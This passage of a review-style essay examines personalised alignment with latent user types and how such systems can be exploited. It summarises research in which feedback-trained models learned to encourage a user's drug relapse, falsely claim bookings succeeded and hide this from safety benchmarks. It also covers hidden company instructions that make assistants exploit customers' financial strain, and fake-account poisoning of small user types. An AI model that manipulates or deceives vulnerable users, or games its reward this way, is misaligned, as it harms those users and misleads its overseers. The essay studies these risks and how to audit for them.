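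Latent types would operate in the third tier. The framework allows much freedom over tone and style, where the researchers see few risks, and less over values. It could also deal with missing options by requiring, in the second tier, that every answer include certain information. But Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2023, before most of the tests described above, and offered no experiment. They did not settle what the second tier should contain, and they acknowledged that anyone with the skill and computing power can run an open model without any bounds.

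The main objection to bounds set by developers is that they bring back the majority's values. Kirk and colleagues supply much of the evidence for this themselves. They call the limits "inherently a normative decision", and their design gives the most control to those at the top. They also describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few paid raters decide what counts as a good answer. In one well-known dataset, about 20 workers supplied 80% of the data, and in another, five contractors supplied half. A safety model trained on such choices would be a single reward of the kind that types were meant to replace, and users could no longer escape it. In a later version of the argument, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues warn that a few developers and researchers risk leaving groups out when they dictate the norms.

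The objection is strongest in the second tier. In the framework's example of a possible limit, a chatbot might express different political views "within the limits of liberal democratic values". Many people would accept that limit, but a theocrat would not consider it neutral, nor would many religious conservatives if a company decided what it meant. A minority might then have little choice beyond the length and tone of the answers it gets.

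Removing the bounds would not remove the developers' values, though, because the starting model already reflects its trainers' choices. The objection better supports narrow bounds chosen by more people. The differences between HH-RLHF and Community Alignment suggest that the choice of annotators, and what developers ask of them, can change what a shared model rewards. The objection is also much weaker against a rule that the model must treat a false claim as false whichever type of user asks about it, since minorities need accurate answers as much as anyone.

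Developers could at least measure how much reward each type loses under a bound, by comparing the type's reward under the best policy with the bound and the best policy without it. Suppose the majority loses 0.1 points and a type that makes up 3% of users loses 3 points. The bound may be enforcing the majority's taste in the name of safety, or it may be preventing a harm that only the 3% want to commit. Developers can't tell which from the rewards, so they would have to look at the responses that the bound blocks.

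## How types can be exploited

A policy that adapts to types can treat a few people badly while treating everyone else well. This can result from training, from the people who have access to the types, or from the people who supply the feedback.

### Training on users' approval

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free to collect and show what customers like, so companies have good reason to train on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model can learn from such clicks. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated three steps until the ratings stopped rising.

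1. The current model talks to simulated users in 160 different situations.
2. A second language model plays the users and rates the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
3. The model trains on these conversations with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs.

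They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Supporting a harmful habit that the user wants to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Not mentioning that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Getting an undecided user to try something harmful, which the user then enjoys | To leave out the drawbacks |
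| Political questions | Sharing the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the first experiments, every user was gameable, meaning that a model could win their positive feedback through harmful behaviour. The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

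The researchers then made most of the therapy users non-gameable, so that they rated honest advice highly. Each user had notes, like those a chatbot might keep in its memory, on their job, history and character. The notes on gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice.

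In one comparison, a model trained with 10% gameable users gave sharply different replies to the same message depending on the notes about the user. The message came from a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take a small dose. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him about relapsing.

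### Recognising gameable users without a type variable

The model had no input for the user's type and only read the text in front of it. A formula that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived to explain over-agreement also helps to explain why 2% of users can be enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the starting model gives a harmful response to prompt $x$. Under the best policy for a reward $r$ with the usual penalty, the odds of a harmful response are

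$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid y \text{ harmful}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid y \text{ safe}\big]},$$

where both averages are over the starting model's responses to $x$. Everything in the formula concerns a single prompt. If the prompt shows that the user is gullible, the ratings from the other 98% of users don't enter into it.

Suppose the starting model encourages a relapse once in 10,000 replies, and a gullible user gives encouragement one extra point. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of encouragement rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the policy encourages the relapse 69% of the time. If a cautious user gives encouragement one point less, the odds fall by the same factor. This result is idealised because, in practice, training can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and it may never produce a very rare one.

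Cues are often less clear than this. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything in the conversation. If a harmful reply gains $a$ points from gameable users and loses $b$ points from others, it raises the average reward when

$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b.$$

If $a = b$, $q$ must exceed one half. When 2% of users are gameable, this requires a cue more than 49 times as common among them as among other users.

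Williams and colleagues tried several kinds of cue in populations where half the users were gameable. When they removed the notes but left clear hints in the message, the model learned to target gameable users faster than before. When the hints were faint, it struggled to do so after one message but not after two. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart by how they continued. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

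In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned from these notes faster than from notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. Removing sensitive traits from a user's profile is therefore weak protection, because a model can learn to use any detail that correlates with being gameable.

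### Why tests and safeguards missed it

A model that harms 2% of its users every time raises the average rate of harm by only two percentage points. It may not raise the rate at all on a benchmark whose questions contain none of the cues that trigger the harm. Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. Scores often barely changed even when all the training users were gameable, and when only 2% were, there was no difference from the original model. Yet the harmful behaviour carried over from the training prompts to new situations, and sometimes to entirely different settings.

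Two safeguards also fell short. The researchers mixed in ordinary safety data, as much as three quarters of the training set in some runs. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in booking assistance the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from booking instead.

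A model can behave well towards ordinary users and still behave badly towards gameable ones, so adding more examples of good behaviour towards ordinary users may not correct the problem. A filter removes only what its judge recognises as harmful, and the ratings still reward whatever gets through. Reading the model's written reasoning did not reliably reveal the harm either, because the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

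### From simulated users to real ones

No real person took part in these experiments. The booking tool failed every time, and Williams and colleagues call the action-advice setting unrealistic, but they argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback, which is plausible. The experiments show that such training can produce targeting, but not how often it would do so with real feedback, which is noisier and may contain weaker cues.

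A follow-up suggests that the effect of model size depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in versions of three of the settings. Half the users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users. This gap shrank with model size in therapy talk (a rank correlation of -0.84) but grew in action advice and political questions (0.81 and 0.72).

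To find out why, they changed the action-advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between model size and harm. The correlation came close to the one in therapy talk only after they also stated the user's vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to be more cautious when told explicitly that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

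Safety training did offer some protection in this study. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it developed gaps as large as those of the smallest chat models. The training method may partly explain this protection. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five responses to the same prompt at each step, so training could only reinforce behaviour that a model produced fairly often. The earlier method picked the extremes from 160 conversations, which gives a rare harmful reply more chance of being reinforced. The models were old and small by current standards, and language models again played the users.

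The researchers also checked whether seven existing safety benchmarks could predict which models would go wrong. They describe only the sycophancy benchmark as useful, and it predicted well only in action advice. A discrimination benchmark also correlated with the gap in two settings, but in opposite directions, much as model size did.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on real users of chatbots that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers found that people often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict thumbs up learns to favour flattery. People also skip the button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, which favours long answers over questions. In one version, the win rate according to a reward model trained on user traffic rose above 70%, but engagement fell.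 Afterwards the developers used predictions of user feedback only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses. This confirms that real clicks are a poor training target, but the report doesn't compare vulnerable users with others, so it isn't evidence that chatbots target vulnerable users.

### Persuading people whose type is known

A company, a political campaign or a thief with access to inferred types could deliberately exploit them. How much this would help depends partly on whether tailored messages persuade better than untailored ones, and experiments have given mixed results. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. Matz and colleagues found that personalised messages written by language models worked better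 than generic ones. But Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring political messages to individuals made them little more persuasive.

Larger experiments on political conversation are consistent with that last result. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to persuade, or prompting it with a good strategy, increased its persuasiveness much more than personalising its arguments did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports the finding in its title, which suggests how persuasive an untrustworthy operator's chatbot could be, but not how much knowing the user's type would add.

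Small average effects of tailoring are not very reassuring, for two reasons. First, they can hide large effects on a few people. If a tailored message works 10 percentage points better on 2% of people and no better on anyone else, the average improvement is 0.2 points, which few experiments could detect. An operator who knows the types can still send the message to just those people. Second, researchers have mostly tailored messages to demographics, political views or personality. Demographics predicted individual judgements poorly in Orlikowski and colleagues' study, and a type inferred from someone's choices might be a better guide. No experiment discussed here has tested persuasion with latent types.

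In a study closer to commercial use, Jiang and colleagues wrote 540 everyday two-option decisions and recorded which option each of 15 models recommended. They then told the models, as a company might in its hidden instructions, to get the customer to choose the other option. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked a model whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

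To measure targeting, they paired each vulnerable customer with a control whose message stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Let $e$ be the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure. The targeting effect is

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}}).$$

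The subtraction removes any general increase in pushiness. In the nine open models, $\tau$ was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress. The models exploited customers who admitted to knowing little slightly less than their controls, and having nobody to talk to made no clear difference. Of the 15 models, 12 used distress or financial strain to support the company's goal. This behaviour is not inevitable, since GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the goal and GPT-5.4-mini used financial strain less often than the matching control statements. The newest Gemini model had larger effects than the open models, at about 20 points.

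The study used invented customers and decisions, and it measured what the assistants wrote, not what people did. But an assistant could exploit a customer's difficulties only if the customer mentioned them. An operator with access to inferred types might know about such difficulties without being told.

### Inferred traits and the law

A type can reveal sensitive information even if nobody has named it. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users have a gambling problem, and 40% of those people fall into a type that contains 10% of all users. Then 20% of that type's members have a gambling problem, four times the overall rate. Even if the developer fitted the type only to predict whether people like excited or cautious answers, anyone who can link it to outside data could use it to identify likely problem gamblers, though they would be wrong about 80% of the people they identified.

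European data protection law gives special protection to information about health, political opinions and some other matters. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection can extend to data that reveal such facts indirectly. A user vector that predicts illness or political views may therefore be sensitive personal data.

The EU's AI Act also bans some uses of such information. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the system wasn't designed to have this effect, so a company whose chatbot learned from people's clicks how to target them could not defend itself simply by saying that nobody intended it.

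The conditions leave gaps. The gameable users in the therapy experiment were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and neither trait is obviously a matter of age, disability or social situation. A separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques might apply, whatever group the person belongs to. The harm must also be significant, and persuading one poor customer to take a voucher worth $270 less than a refund may not qualify. An authority would also need evidence that the system distorted people's behaviour, which is hard to find if the system does this to one user in fifty.

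### Feedback meant to mislead

Annotators can misreport their preferences to change the result. Park and colleagues give an example in which annotators divide a probability of 1 between two answers. All but one give the first answer 0.2 and the second 0.8, while the last annotator's true preference is 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gave each answer and rescales them to sum to 1. If everyone reports honestly, the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, so the first answer gets one third. If the last annotator instead reports 13/15 for the first answer and 2/15 for the second, the lowest probabilities become 0.2 and 2/15, and the first answer gets 0.6.

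One person has imposed their exact view, however many others there are. A plain average would be much harder to move, since with 1,000 annotators the same lie would raise the first answer's share by less than 0.03 percentage points. Giving weight to the least satisfied person or type protects minorities, but it also rewards people for pretending to be dissatisfied.

Park and colleagues propose a remedy from auction theory, in which each annotator pays for the harm that their report does to the others. Let $P_j$ be annotator $j$'s report and $d$ a measure of distance between opinions. The rule chooses the aggregate $A$ with the smallest total distance to all the reports, and annotator $i$ pays

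$$c_i = \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, A) - \min_{p} \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, p).$$

(The printed formula has an index error, corrected here.) The second sum is the lowest total loss the others could have if annotator $i$ were absent, and $i$'s report cannot change it. Suppose that $i$'s true opinion is $p_i$, and that $i$ wants the aggregate to be close to it and the payment to be small. Apart from the fixed second sum, $i$'s total loss is $d(p_i, A) + \sum_{j \ne i} d(P_j, A)$. If $i$ reports honestly, the rule minimises this quantity, so $i$ cannot do better by lying.

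In the next table's example, four annotators give the first answer 0.2 and a fifth has a true opinion of 0.6. Distance is the squared difference, so the rule is a plain average.

| What the fifth annotator does | Aggregate | Loss from the outcome | Payment | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.6 honestly | 0.28 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.128 |
| Exaggerates and reports 1 | 0.36 | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.160 |
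| Opens ten accounts that each report 0.76 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Under the theorem, annotators can't gain by exaggerating, but they can gain by opening more accounts, because each account changes the average only slightly and is therefore charged very little. The theorem assumes that each person reports once, that annotators weigh money against the outcome on a common scale, and that somebody can charge them. Park and colleagues suggest a government tax or adjusted payments from the company. Adjusted pay seems feasible for hired annotators, but few users would agree to be charged for giving a thumbs down.

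### Capturing a small type

Fake accounts are a particular problem for small types. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that ordinary users can spread false information through a model with only a small amount of malicious feedback. Dividing users into types can lower the number of fake accounts an attacker needs, because the attacker only has to outvote the members of one type.

If 3% of 1,000 genuine annotators belong to the type that wants short answers, an attacker with 31 accounts outnumbers the type's 30 real members. The accounts join the type by always choosing short answers, so they look like better members than the real ones, who pick the long answer 12% of the time. The attacker then uses the accounts to promote a product. In this example, all genuine annotators prefer a neutral answer to an advertisement 88% of the time, while the planted accounts always choose the advertisement.

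| | Share preferring the neutral answer, before | After 31 planted accounts | Planted accounts needed to reverse the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | 88% | 85% | 761 |
| Separate reward for the 3% type | 88% | 43% | 23 |

The calculation assumes that the algorithm assigns every real and planted member to the same type. In practice it would miss some real members, so an attacker might need fewer accounts. If the algorithm allows more types, it might instead put the planted accounts in a type of their own. That would protect the real members, but an aggregation rule that ignores group size would give the invented type as much influence as any other.

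Developers can verify identities, limit how fast new accounts gain influence, and check whether a type's preferences reappear among freshly recruited people. They can also let a small type's reward differ from the population's only when the evidence is strong. This would work well against the product advertisement, since people who want short answers aren't especially likely to want advertisements. But it would also make developers slower to recognize a real minority with an unusual need.

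### Would an explicit type help attackers or auditors?

The case against an explicit type variable is that it makes targeting easy. An operator doesn't have to search conversations for signs of weakness if the system has already sorted people by how they respond. The policy also gets a reliable cue in training. Williams and colleagues note that feedback from paid annotators is usually harder to game than feedback from users, because the model has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. Conditioning the policy on the annotator's type removes that protection. A clear cue would also help the policy avoid mistakes that other people might notice and report, such as the 20% of harmful conversations with non-gameable users in the identical-openings test.

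The experiments with favourite colours and writing style suggest that leaving out an explicit type variable offers little protection against exploitation. If training rewards targeting, the policy can find its own cues, and nobody will have a list of the groups it has learned to distinguish. With an explicit variable, an auditor can keep the question fixed, change the type, and compare the answers.

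Suppose a policy gives harmful replies in 20% of its conversations with a type that makes up 2% of users, and the auditor's grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. A random sample of 500 conversations will contain about two harmful replies and five false alarms, which looks much like a sample from a harmless policy. If there are ten types and the auditor tests each with 50 conversations, about ten replies to the affected type will be harmful, while the other types will average half a false alarm each.

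Testing by type works only if the harm depends on the type. If gameable users are spread evenly across all ten types, 2% of each type is gameable, and testing by type is no better than random sampling. A policy can also combine the type with cues in the prompt, so auditors should vary both, using matched messages like those of Jiang and colleagues. The messages should include subtle cues as well as plain statements of vulnerability, because the larger models tested by Eshuijs and colleagues responded very differently to the two. If a policy uses a user vector instead, there is no list of types to test, and an auditor would have to search a continuous space for vectors that lead to harmful behaviour.

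Auditors also need access to more than conversations, which are all they can see from outside. Jiang and colleagues' best detectors separated exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones with 83% accuracy when they could read both the customer's message and the reply. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data, and they missed more cases among vulnerable customers than among the controls. When the company had told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals could barely tell whether a sales push came from the company or from the model itself.

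The variable is therefore most useful when independent auditors can set it and operators can't read it. A developer who gives operators the types but keeps auditors out would probably do better without explicit types. Even with good access, auditors can find targeting only after training has produced it. Keeping users' clicks out of the training objective, or giving them little weight as Meta's developers did, removes some of the incentive for targeting beforehand.
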